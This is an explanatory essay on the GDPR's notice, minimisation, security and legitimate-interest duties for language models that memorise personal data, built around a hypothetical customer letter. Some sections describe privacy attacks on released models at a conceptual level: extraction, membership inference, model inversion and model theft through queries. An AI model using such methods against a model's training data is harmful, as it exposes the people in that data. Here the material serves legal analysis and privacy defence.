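# The GDPR's data protection duties and their limits as safeguards against privacy breaches from published models

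## How released models can reveal the people in their training data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal information, requires organisations to tell people how they collect and use their information, and to handle it lawfully and securely. But a machine-learning model trained on people's records can retain traces of those records, and anyone who later uses or downloads the model may be able to extract some of them, even if the company that trained it restricts access. Regulators, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the GDPR's duties still apply to data retained in a released model, and about how much those duties help the people concerned.

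### The law's basic terms

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since May 2018. It binds organisations established in the Union, wherever their computers are. It also binds organisations outside the Union if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor what those people do there. People's nationality makes no difference. The main exemptions cover national security, police work (which has a separate law) and what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons. Someone who downloads a model and probes it at home out of curiosity may therefore have no duties under the GDPR.

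Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human being, not a company, and the person the information concerns is called the data subject. The information does not have to include a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national data protection regulators agree common positions, gives the example of a street camera in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), released for consultation in July. Many people on the street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. The two facts together identify that person within that street, although neither fact would do so alone.

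Processing covers almost anything done with personal data, including collecting it, storing it, consulting it, sharing it, erasing it and training a model on it. The organisation that decides why and how the data is processed is the controller, and it answers for compliance to a national regulator, called a supervisory authority. A firm that only processes data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud company, is a processor and has fewer duties. The GDPR prohibits processing some kinds of data, including health data, unless one of its listed exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

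Anonymous data is information from which nobody is identifiable by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR does not apply to it, so a model that counts as anonymous is exempt from the duties that apply to one containing personal data, which can save a good deal of money and effort. How to decide whether a model is anonymous is in dispute.

### How a letter ends up in the weights

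Suppose a company has 10,000 letters from its customers and wants a model that drafts replies to such letters. It fine-tunes an existing language model, which means it continues the model's training on a smaller collection of its own. One of the letters comes from Anna, who mentions in passing that she has a rare illness. In the GDPR's terms, the company is the controller, Anna is a data subject, and her remark is data about health. Deleting her name might not change that. If the letter also gives her town, the town and the illness together may single her out in the same way as the suit and the dog.

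A model is a mathematical function, and *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) defines its weights as the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, a program takes a stretch of the customer's letter and computes the model's prediction for the next word. It compares the prediction with the word she wrote and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Then it shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. It repeats this for each stretch of text, usually going through the whole collection more than once.

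A trained model contains weights, not the documents it was trained on. A linear regression (a straight-line fit) has only a handful of weights, and they don't preserve individual records because they are summary statistics of the data, much like averages. A large language model has billions, which, as Brännvall and colleagues note, gives it the capacity to retain details of individual records. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the request of the Irish regulator, says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, meaning that it has been changed into mathematical form but is still recoverable in some cases.

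Rare details and repeated records get into the weights in different ways. Most of what customers write is predictable from what other customers write. "I am writing to complain about" appears in hundreds of letters, so the program can lower the loss on Anna's opening line by capturing how people open such letters. Nothing in the other 9,999 letters helps to predict the name of her illness, so the adjustments that lower the loss at that point tie the name to the particular words around it. With repeated records, every copy causes another round of adjustment towards the same words, so a letter that appears six times in the collection affects the weights more than one that appears once.

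Researchers have a precise version of this idea. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and comparison of attacks on image models, use a definition of memorisation that Vitaly Feldman proposed:

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D^{\setminus i})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

$A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the training data, and $D^{\setminus i}$ the same data without record $i$. In Anna's letter, $x_i$ is the words leading up to the illness and $y_i$ is its name. Because training involves chance, suppose we train 100 models with her letter and 100 without it. If 80 of the models trained with her letter complete the sentence correctly, and 5 of the others do, the score is 0.75. For "I am writing to complain about", the two numbers would be nearly equal and the score close to zero, however well the models complete the phrase.

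The definition can give repeated records a low score even when the model reproduces them. If Anna's letter is in the data six times, removing one copy changes very little, so the score is low even though the model may reproduce the letter perfectly. Protecting a person rather than a record requires comparing training on all the data about her with training on none of it.

A model can memorise training data even without overfitting, which means fitting that data so closely that it does badly on anything new. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research that distinguishes the two. In that research, unintended memorisation begins early in training and peaks when the model's error on unseen data is lowest, which is about where a careful engineer would stop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology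 (NIST, 2025) also cites a theoretical result by Feldman that a learner sometimes has to memorise to come close to the best achievable accuracy. The company cannot solve the problem simply by removing the oddest letters, because of what Wen and colleagues describe as the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed records leaves other records exposed.

### What an outsider can learn

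Extraction is the recovery of training data, word for word or nearly so, from a model's answers or its weights. What the outsider gets is the content: in Anna's case, the sentence about her illness. It does not always take an attacker. The EDPB points out that people can come upon personal data by accident in ordinary use of a model, and the usual name for output that repeats training data is regurgitation. There is a complication, which is that language models also produce fluent passages with no original behind them. A stranger who obtains a plausible letter from "Anna" cannot tell from the text alone whether she wrote it. (A false statement about her health may not be much of an improvement from her point of view.)

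Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, and the outsider must already have the record or a good guess at it. The method works because a model's predictions tend to fit its training texts slightly better than similar texts from elsewhere. Researchers judge an attack by how much it beats random guessing. Whether the answer hurts anyone depends on what the people in the training data have in common. NIST's example is a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data means having the disease. Similarly, the fact that Anna once wrote to the company reveals little about her if it sells garden furniture, but if it sells equipment for people with one particular condition, that fact reveals her diagnosis even if the model never reproduces a word of her letter. Membership inference can also be a step in extraction, because it helps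 to separate real training text from text the model invented.

Reconstruction means calculating an estimate of a training record, which the model may never output. The arithmetic is older than machine learning, and the EDPB's draft guidelines give a small example. A firm publishes that its engineers together earn €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Neither total is about an individual, but anyone with both sources can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. A model's answers or weights can be used in the same way as the published total.

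*Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018), an early legal analysis of the problem, describes a medical example. Researchers took a model that calculated doses of an anticoagulant whose effect depends on the patient's genes. Using the model and some demographic facts about patients, they estimated the patients' genetic markers, which the model was never meant to reveal. In further work, researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition system.

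NIST observes that model inversion tends to produce a typical member of a category rather than an actual training record. In face recognition, each category is one person, so a typical image still shows what that person looks like. When a category contains thousands of people, the result may be a composite that resembles no one in particular. Other attacks do recover actual training examples from a model's weights, though so far only on simple kinds of network and under restrictive conditions.

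Veale and colleagues record that some critics saw no breach of privacy in the anticoagulant case. The link between genes and dose holds for patients generally, so someone who knows it can make a decent guess about a patient who was never in the data, and it seems odd to call that a leak of the patient's record. The EDPB's draft guidelines treat a similar case this way. A bank learns from old loans that people with certain characteristics often default, and concludes that a new applicant is a bad risk. That conclusion is about the applicant but does not come from the applicant's record, because there was none. One can separate the cases by asking again what would happen without the record. If the guess about Anna would be just as good had she never written, the model has disclosed a fact about people like her, but if it would be worse, some of the information came from her letter. Veale and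 colleagues rely on such a difference when they describe model inversion as recovering characteristics more accurately for people in the training data than for people outside it.

The vocabulary varies between sources. Wen and colleagues reserve "data reconstruction" for the recovery of an entire training set, while NIST applies it to a single person's data. The EDPB uses "extraction" for data that someone deduces from the model itself with little or no querying.

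### From in-house use to open weights

Who gets the chance to try any of this depends on how the company lets the model out. The main options form a scale.

| Form of release | Who can reach the model | What limits remain | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | The company's own staff | Logins, logs, internal rules | Yes |
| Query service | Customers or the public, through its answers only | Accounts, caps on questions, filters on answers | Yes, except for answers already given |
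| Weights shared under contract | Named partners, who hold a full copy | The terms of the contract, and whatever controls the partner keeps up | No |
| Open weights | Anyone | A licence, at most | No |

Curious employees or intruders can still probe a model that a company keeps in-house, but the company knows who has access and can log what they do.

When a company offers a model as a query service, it keeps the weights on its own machines and returns only answers. Security researchers call this black-box access, and possession of the weights white-box access. The company can require users to register, limit how much they ask, and reduce the answers to a bare label such as "complaint" or "refund request". Brännvall and colleagues note that a determined user can spread questions over many accounts, that attacks can succeed with labels alone, and that someone may later apply a better method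 to saved answers, even after the service closes. NIST adds that outsiders can sometimes use a long series of queries to work out the weights or build a close imitation of the model. This is theft of the model rather than the training data, but it makes attacks that need white-box access possible.

Most of the controls in the previous paragraph stop working once the company hands over the model's weights. The recipient can query the model without limit and inspect its internals. Output filters don't help because, as the EDPB notes, they may make a query less likely to return personal data without affecting what someone with direct access can extract. A contract with a named partner limits who holds a copy and gives the company someone to sue, but the partner has the same technical access as the public would have under an open-weight release. Brännvall and colleagues treat the two cases alike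 on withdrawal, and point out that a partner's means of identifying people may grow after the hand-over, for instance when a data breach elsewhere supplies missing information about someone. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB expresses reservations about contracts as a safeguard because the parties can revise or disregard them.

Some releases combine approaches. A provider might keep the first part of a model behind an interface and hand over the last few layers. A service open to everyone can still limit what each user gets. "Controlled release" here means any release short of open weights in which the provider restricts, by technical means or by contract, who may use a model or what they may do with it.

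Providers have good reasons to give customers a model's weights, and some of them concern privacy. In 2018, Veale and colleagues described a trade in packaged models, which customers preferred when an online service was too slow or when their queries were sensitive, as with medical records. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send its patients' details to the provider, but giving the hospital the model can expose the people whose data trained it.

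Anna's company has to choose between offering its letter-writing model as a paid query service, with accounts and limits, and publishing the weights. Publishing would let other firms run the model on their own letters without showing them to anybody, and let outside developers inspect and improve it. If the company runs a service and someone finds a new way to extract training data from models like this one, it can tighten the limits, retrain the model without Anna's letter, or shut the service down, though it can't take back answers already given. If it publishes the weights, it can later take down the download page, but existing copies will keep whatever they hold of her letter.

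## What the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about their data

Before Anna's company trains a model on her letter, it must tell her that it plans to, whether it intends to keep the model in-house or publish the weights. Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires controllers to process personal data lawfully, fairly and "in a transparent manner" towards the person the data concerns. Articles 12 to 15 give the details. People get most of the required information through a privacy notice, usually a web page linked from a form or an email.

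### What goes into a notice, and when

Article 12 requires a controller to give people information concisely, in clear and plain language, somewhere easy to find, and free of charge. When someone makes a request, for instance for a copy of her data, the controller has one month to respond, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. It may refuse or charge a fee only if the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

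A notice that has to contain so much is hard to keep concise. In 2017, the national regulators in the Article 29 Working Party recommended layered notices in their *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679*. A short first layer gives the main points and links to the rest. It should include whatever will affect people most or might surprise them. The EDPB, the Working Party's successor, still relies on these guidelines.

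The information a controller must give people depends on where it got their data. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, and Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere, such as from another company or the open web. Under Article 15, the right of access, a person can ask whether a controller is processing their data and get a copy of it, along with much of the same information.

| Information | Data from the person (Article 13) | Data from elsewhere (Article 14) | On request (Article 15) |
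|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's identity and contact details, and those of any data protection officer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purposes of the processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal basis, and the interest pursued if the basis is legitimate interest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Categories of data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recipients, or categories of recipients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfers outside the EU and the safeguards for them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
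| Storage period, or how the controller decides it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person's rights, including complaint to a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the data | No | Yes | Yes, if not the person |
| Whether the person has to supply the data, and what happens otherwise | Yes | No | No |
| Automated decisions: their logic and likely consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of the data | No | No | Yes |

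Recipients include processors, such as a cloud provider. The row on automated decisions covers decisions made without human involvement that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. It does not cover using a model to draft letters.

Article 13 requires the controller to give notice when it obtains the data. Article 14 allows a reasonable period of at most a month, but the controller must give notice sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data to someone else before then.

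In *Information to Be Provided Where Data Are Collected from the Data Subject*, a practitioner's guide to Article 13, Thomas Helbing advises naming specific purposes and matching each to its legal basis. A controller that relies on legitimate interest must also state that interest in its privacy notice. If it doesn't, it cannot rely on that basis, and the model training may have no legal basis.

Suppose Anna wrote to complain about a late delivery, and the notice she saw then covered the handling of complaints. Training a model is a new purpose, and under Article 13(3) the company has to tell her about it before it starts. (Whether it may reuse the letter for that purpose is a separate matter, which depends partly on how far the new purpose fits with the old one.)

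*Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2024 opinion in which Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, considered a similar reuse of old files. A government agency wanted to check whether new applicants for a student disability supplement had sent enough documents, using a system trained on about 3,000 past applications. The files held names, identity numbers and details of people's health and social circumstances. Datatilsynet accepted that existing law allowed the agency to build the system, but said a notice on the agency's website would not be enough. The agency had to contact the past applicants, whom the regulator described as "a vulnerable target group", by post or digital mail.

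Anna's company is in much the same position. It has old letters, some containing health information, and addresses for the people who wrote them. An opinion given to one Danish public body doesn't bind other regulators, but it's hard to see why a company with 10,000 email addresses should be allowed to do less.

Anna can also use Article 15 afterwards. The company can search its archive for her name, send her a copy of the letter and confirm that it used the letter for training. It cannot search the model's weights in the same way, and whether Article 15 covers them depends on whether they contain personal data, which is disputed. The article does not entitle her to the results of any test of what the model can reproduce.

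### When the controller can't reach people

If Anna's letter also mentions her brother, who drives her to hospital, Article 14 applies to his data because the company got it from her rather than from him. The company may have only his first name to contact him with.

Article 14(5) has four exceptions to the duty to inform people. A controller need not inform people if they already have the information, if a law with suitable protections expressly provides for the controller to obtain or disclose the data, or if professional secrecy requires the data to stay confidential. Under Article 14(5)(b), it also need not inform them if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the aims of the processing. A controller that relies on Article 14(5)(b) must take appropriate measures to protect the people concerned, which always include making the information public.

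Article 13 has only one exception, for people who already have the information, though the European Commission proposed adding others in November 2025. The company therefore can't currently refuse to inform Anna on the grounds that writing to 10,000 customers is too much work. It may be able to give that reason for not informing the relatives and neighbours mentioned in the customers' letters.

The exception matters most for web scraping, the use of automated tools to collect material from public websites. AI developers gather much of their training data this way. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted as a draft on 7 July, cover scraping by private organisations but not a company's use of its own customer letters. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, and the law firm Reed Smith does not expect a final version before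 the end of 2026.

The EDPB accepts that developers who scrape at scale will often find it difficult, and sometimes objectively impossible, to identify and inform people. But it adds that controllers should not routinely rely on the exception to the duty to inform unless they work on public archives, research or statistics. The developer has to weigh the effort of informing people against how not knowing would affect them. It assesses the dataset as a whole, not each piece of data, and considers the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. The law firm Slaughter and May reads this as requiring a fresh evaluation for each dataset.

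The draft gives two examples. In the first, a developer collects a very large volume of posts from social media and discussion forums, going back 20 years and without direct identifiers. The data may cover millions of people whom the developer has no way to contact, so informing each one would take disproportionate effort. It publishes a notice instead, and excludes pages on which people are directly identifiable. In the second, a provider wants to fine-tune a language model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their full names and email addresses, and the EDPB expects it to write to them individually.

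A developer in the first position still has to publish everything Article 14 would have required in an individual notice, including the categories of data, the purposes, the legal basis and the sources. If it scraped the data from the web, it should describe its crawler, the program that visits the pages. If listing every source would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, the developer should list as many as it can and state what kinds it left out and why. The EDPB calls it good practice to publish the scraped addresses in searchable form, with dates, so that someone who posted on a forum in 2011, for example, could look up that forum. Developers who buy a ready-made dataset should also say how to contact whoever collected it.

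The EDPB suggests measures beyond a web page. A developer could publish its data protection impact assessment, in which a controller assesses a project's risks before starting it. It could also keep an opt-out list on which people register their accounts before any scraping begins. Both measures depend on people finding out about the developer, and critics object that hardly anyone reads public notices.

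People who get no individual notice don't necessarily have less at stake. A forum post with no name on it can still describe a rare illness in a small town, and a model can memorise an old post as readily as a recent one. A developer could consider these risks when it weighs how not being told affects people, or when it counts its safeguards, which presumably include protection against memorisation. But the draft's discussion of the exception doesn't specifically cover how likely the model is to reproduce someone's words, and I expect developers to find the number of people and the age of the data easier to document.

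A full notice doesn't make the training lawful. A developer relying on legitimate interest has to consider what people could reasonably expect, and in the EDPB's view, meeting the duty to inform people isn't enough to make them expect a use of their data. The notice is one piece of evidence about their expectations, and another is whether the site they posted on tried to keep scrapers out.

### Naming the recipients

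A notice must name the recipients of the data or describe the kinds of recipient. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about a controller that had omitted a recipient from its notice.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under resolution, a procedure used instead of ordinary insolvency. It then had to consider whether the bank's shareholders and creditors should get compensation. PayTechLaw's *Milestone in Data Protection* describes the process. People first proved who they were and what they had owned, then submitted comments. The SRB sent comments to Deloitte, a consultancy carrying out a valuation, with a code in place of each commenter's identity. Deloitte did not have the information it needed to trace the codes back to people.

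The SRB's privacy notice didn't mention Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, and the Supervisor found a breach of the duty to inform. The SRB challenged that finding in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and won. The court reasoned that the Supervisor had not shown that the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view, so there might have been no recipient to name.

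The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. The duty to inform is part of the relationship between the controller and the person who provides the data, and it arises when the controller collects the data. Whether the person is identifiable must therefore be judged at that time and from the controller's perspective. The SRB knew who had written each comment, so it had to tell those people about Deloitte before sending it the comments, even if Deloitte couldn't identify them. The Court treated whether coded comments are personal data for the firm that receives them as a separate question. It sent the case back to the General Court, according to the legal journal eucrim, but the point about notice is settled.

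The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. The law firm De Bandt explains that the findings also apply under the GDPR.

If, when it collects customers' letters, Anna's company already plans to send them to an outside AI firm, it has to tell the customers about that firm, even if it will remove the names first. The judgment is less helpful for a model, because Deloitte received the comments themselves, while a partner that receives weights gets a file of numbers, and the Court did not have to decide what a set of weights contains. The company has to mention the partner only if those numbers contain Anna's data from the company's point of view, because only then is the partner a recipient. The company can no longer settle that question by arguing that the partner could find out little about Anna.

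### What regulators have found in practice

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) draws on its dealings with companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. This supervision is voluntary and takes place largely before launch. Most of it ended in recommendations rather than penalties.

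Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency. The DPC's charts count recommendations, so this figure shouldn't be read as a rate of violations. It does suggest that supervisors very often wanted companies to change what they told people. Some companies had what they believed were legitimate reasons to withhold information. For instance, a fraudster who knows how a fraud detector works can try to evade it.

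The DPC objected to where companies put their privacy notices as well as to what the notices said. It told companies not to rely on notices that are hard to find, that don't address the users, or that sit with a feature people never open. It also insisted that explaining the processing afterwards can't make up for failing to inform people beforehand, so Anna's company could not train first and put a paragraph on its website later.

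These findings come from large firms that were talking to their regulator before launch, and smaller companies may do better or worse. A joint action the EDPB announced in March should provide broader evidence. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 authorities are examining how controllers in different sectors comply with Articles 12 to 14, and will pool their findings in a single report. The law firm CMS notes that the results of such actions appear the following year, which would be 2027.

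The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has decided that for some uses of data no notice would be enough. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' accounts. A company can inform the user who connects the account, but the people who wrote to that user are likely to know nothing about it. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, declares that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and records the companies' commitments not to do it. Anna's case differs because she wrote to the company itself. The DPC also told the companies not to train on health data unless they comply fully with the GDPR, which is closer to her situation.

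### A notice for Anna

Suppose the company wants to start training in June, relies on legitimate interest for ordinary letters, and asks for explicit consent to use what people wrote about their health. It could email Anna something like this:

A company that wants to train a model on a customer's old complaint letter might send this notice: "We are [company], [address]. You can contact our data protection officer at [email]. We kept the letter you wrote to us last year about a late delivery so that we could deal with your complaint. From 1 June, we would also like to use it to train a computer model that drafts replies to customers. Our legal basis is our legitimate interest in answering letters faster (Article 6(1)(f) GDPR). Your letter mentions your health. We will leave that part out unless you tell us, using the link below, that we may include it. You can withdraw your consent at any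 time. Our cloud provider, [name], will store the letters and run the training in Ireland. We will not send the letters outside the EU. We will delete the training copy after 12 months. You can ask us for a copy of your data, and ask us to correct it, erase it or restrict our use of it. You can object to our using your letter for training. You do not have to give us any further information, and your answer will not affect your complaint. You can also complain to [supervisory authority]."

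The email puts the new use near the top, as the Working Party's advice on surprising uses would suggest, and gives Anna time to object. It could link to a page with more detail. The company would probably have to rely on a public notice to inform her brother, unless it took the simpler step of removing passages about other people before training.

### Whether the notice must mention the risk of a leak

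Anna could read that email carefully and consent without learning that a stranger might get the model to produce the sentence about her illness. If the company believes its model is anonymous, it could send her the same email whether it plans to keep the model on its own computers or publish the weights.

A few of the listed items come close. If publishing the model is a purpose in its own right, a specific statement of purposes would include it. If the weights contain personal data, anyone who receives them is a recipient, so the company would have to mention its partners or, for an open-weight release, the public. It would also have to disclose the transfer if a partner is outside the EU. The stated storage period of 12 months would be wrong if copies of the weights will hold parts of her letter indefinitely. Regulators do hold companies to these details. Mondaq's *Data protection enforcement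 in Ireland* reports that the DPC found TikTok in breach of Article 13 partly because its 2021 privacy policy did not name the countries outside the EU to which it transferred data.

All of these items except the purpose depend on the weights counting as personal data. None of them covers how likely the model is to reveal personal data. The only item on consequences concerns automated decisions, so it doesn't apply to a model that drafts letters.

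There is a good argument that the company has to tell her anyway, because the principles of fairness and transparency can require more than the lists in Articles 13 and 14. The GDPR opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its aims. Under Recital 60, a controller should provide any further information that fairness requires in the circumstances. Recital 39 states more directly that people should be "made aware of risks, rules, safeguards and rights". The Working Party's transparency guidelines build on this by advising that, where processing is complex, technical or unexpected, controllers should separately spell out its most important consequences for people and consider whether there are particular risks to bring to their attention.

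Training a model on a complaint about a parcel seems to fit that description. Anna expects staff to read her letter, but she has no reason to expect that part of it might be recoverable from a product the company gives to other firms. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB recognises that a model which memorises and reproduces training data creates additional privacy risks, and that developers can't easily delete personal data from a model after training. The best time for Anna to object is therefore before training, but she can hardly judge whether to do so if nobody has told her what might go wrong. Her consent to the use of her health information must also be informed, so the argument for telling her is stronger for that part of the letter.

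The argument against a duty to warn people about risks starts from the wording of Article 13(2). It introduces its list as the further information "necessary to ensure fair and transparent processing", which suggests that the legislators had already decided what further information fairness requires. The GDPR also requires warnings explicitly elsewhere. Article 49 requires a controller to inform people of the possible risks before they consent to certain transfers outside the EU, and Article 34 requires it to tell them about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk. Articles 13 and 14 contain no similar requirement. Recitals help to interpret a law but don't create duties of their own, and the Working Party's guidelines are not binding. The GDPR provides for risks to be assessed in an impact assessment, which controllers don't have to publish.

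One can also reply that, in practice, nobody can measure what a model reveals before it exists, and the company's model might reproduce no letters at all. Privacy notices don't state the chance that someone will hack the customer database either, although that chance is real and Anna might like to know it.

I think the practical reply justifies leaving out a number but not leaving out a plain warning. The company can't tell Anna in May that the model has a 2% chance of completing her sentence. But it may well know by then that it intends to publish the weights, and it can explain in two lines that models sometimes repeat parts of their training data and that it won't be able to recall published copies. The comparison with hacking isn't quite right either, because text can come out of a published model even when nothing has gone wrong with the company's plans. The reply is stronger when it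 relies on the text of the articles, and a company that sent Anna the email above could fairly claim to have covered the list.

The EDPB has not yet settled the point for scraped data in its guidance. Its draft describes what a public notice should contain, down to the characteristics of the crawler, but includes neither the risk of memorisation nor the form in which the developer will release the model. An estimate of the memorisation risk would most likely appear in a published impact assessment, but the draft makes publishing the assessment optional.

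## The view that the GDPR's duties protect people if they are enforced

A privacy notice doesn't change what a model retains, but the GDPR also governs which data a company may train on, how it trains, and who it allows to access the model. Supervisory authorities generally assume that these duties are enough if companies comply. Many campaigners agree, including some who are very critical of the authorities. The Vienna organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, brings complaints under the GDPR as it stands and opposes plans to loosen it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts that legitimate interest can be a proper legal basis for training AI when companies apply the test for it correctly. On this view, a company that fully complied with the GDPR would rarely release a model from which a stranger could recover Anna's illness, so if such a model is released,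 somebody has probably broken the law.

### Duties that apply before and during training

Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Anna's company wants a model that drafts replies, so it needs examples of how people complain and how its staff answer them. It has little use for customers' names and even less for their diagnoses. If it cuts the sentence about Anna's illness before training, the model can't memorise that sentence, so no one can later extract it from the weights.

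The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping set out steps for applying the principle. Before collecting anything, a developer should consider whether synthetic data (artificial text that resembles real text) would do instead. It should then define precisely what data it wants, filter out certain categories, and avoid sites that by their nature hold a lot of data in those categories. After collection, it can filter again, replace some of the real data with synthetic data, or remove identifying details.

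Some of these steps work better than others. The draft mentions syntax-based filters, which detect text with a recognisable form, such as an email address. Such a filter would catch Anna's phone number but miss "since my diagnosis I can't carry parcels upstairs". The draft also mentions avoiding duplicates to improve data quality. This also reduces memorisation, because repeated letters affect the weights more than letters that appear once.

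Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means that a controller must build the GDPR's principles into its methods when choosing them and keep applying those principles while processing the data. For a model, those choices include its size, how many times training goes through the letters, and how the model is released. They also include whether to use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what training produces. In the usual method, the program caps the adjustment that any one record can cause and adds random noise to the total. If the company applies the cap to each customer rather than each letter, six copies of Anna's letter are held to the same cap as one. Differential privacy usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

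The second paragraph of Article 25, which covers default settings, may contain the GDPR's most useful sentence against careless publication. It requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become accessible "without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons". That wording fits an open-weight release as well as a social media profile. If the weights contain Anna's sentence in recoverable form, publishing them makes it accessible, without any action by Anna, to anyone with the skill to extract it. The argument works only if the weights contain personal data.

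Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including protection against unauthorised disclosure and regular testing of that protection. A company that runs a query service can comply by checking accounts, capping queries, filtering answers and hiring people to attack the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up most of those controls, so the protection it relies on must already be built into the weights. Someone who thinks the law is adequate would see this as a reason not to publish a model that can't be secured afterwards, rather than as a gap in the law.

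Under Article 35, a controller must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale processing of health data is one of the listed cases. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and the measures against them. A company that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore consider, before training the model, whether personal data could be extracted from it. If the company builds a model for its own staff and later decides to publish it, the risk has changed and Article 35(11) requires a review.

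If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the company's measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult its supervisory authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 if the case is complex, and can prohibit the processing. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a licence for dangerous models, though it depends on the company recognising and reporting the danger.

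Breaches of Articles 25, 32, 35 and 36 carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits rise to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, including minimisation and the need for a legal basis. Authorities can also order a company to stop processing or to erase data, which may worry an AI developer more than the fine.

The duties in Articles 25 and 32 depend partly on cost and the state of the art, so Anna's company could argue that differential privacy would have made its drafts unusable. But the same wording lets the standard rise without new legislation. A regulator may now be able to reasonably expect a protection that only a few research groups could apply in 2018.

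### The three-step test for legitimate interest

A company also needs a legal basis for the training. The EDPB notes that private organisations that scrape data for generative AI often rely on legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. To use it, they have to pass a three-step test, which EDPB Opinion 28/2024 sets out for AI models.

The company starts by identifying its interest, which must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users. Wanting to answer letters faster should qualify, but the chance that the letters may be useful for AI one day should not.

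Then the company has to show that the training is necessary, which means that it would serve the interest and that no less intrusive method would do so. Authorities should pay particular attention to the amount of personal data. If the model would draft replies about as well after training on letters with names and health details removed, the company has no good case for using the full letters.

The same reasoning applies to the release. A company that only wants to answer its own mail faster doesn't need to publish the model's weights. If it wants to publish them, it has to name an interest that publication serves, such as letting outside developers improve the model, and explain why a query service would not be enough. This requirement could be demanding, but it is uncertain whether regulators will apply it so strictly, and it doesn't apply to a release that involves no personal data.

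The last step is the balancing test, in which the company weighs its interest against those of the people in the data. The EDPB includes in this test the nature of the data, the context, the possible further consequences and what people could reasonably expect. Anna gave her details to a customer service department to get a parcel, which counts against using them in a model for other firms. Her remark about her health weighs more than her views on couriers do.

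If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add mitigating measures, some of which address memorisation. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones, and leaving time between collection and training so that people can object. A company could also let people opt out without giving a reason, or let them report that a model has memorised or regurgitated their data. Once the model is in use, the company could filter its answers. The EDPB's draft on scraping adds that measures against memorisation, regurgitation and attacks are relevant even though developers take them at a later stage. A developer's right to collect forum posts may therefore depend partly on how it plans to train the model later.

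The EDPB warns against confusing mitigating measures with what the GDPR requires anyway. If Article 32 already obliges Anna's company to test its model against known attacks, the company can't count that test in its favour when its interests are weighed against those of the people whose data it uses. As protections become standard, companies should get less credit for them. The line is hard to draw because the "appropriate" level of security depends on the risk, so the same measure might be compulsory for a hospital and voluntary for a furniture shop. The Opinion leaves authorities to assess the measures case by case.

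Health data needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis. Scrapers can hardly avoid picking up some of it, and few could get consent from everyone concerned. In *GC and Others*, a case about search engines that link to pages containing sensitive information, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing such data applies to a search engine within the limits of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In its draft, the EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant when a scraper collects sensitive data incidentally, provided that it takes measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data. Anna's company would have trouble using this argument because it isn't scraping, it holds the letters, and it knows that customers mention their health.

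Failing the test can also have consequences for other firms. If personal data remains in a model and another company puts that model to use, the EDPB expects authorities to consider whether that company checked how the developer had obtained the data. The check should be more thorough where the risks are higher, and should cover any finding by an authority or a court that the developer broke the law. A ruling against Anna's company could therefore make its model hard to sell. (This doesn't apply if the model is anonymous.)

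### What enforcement has achieved
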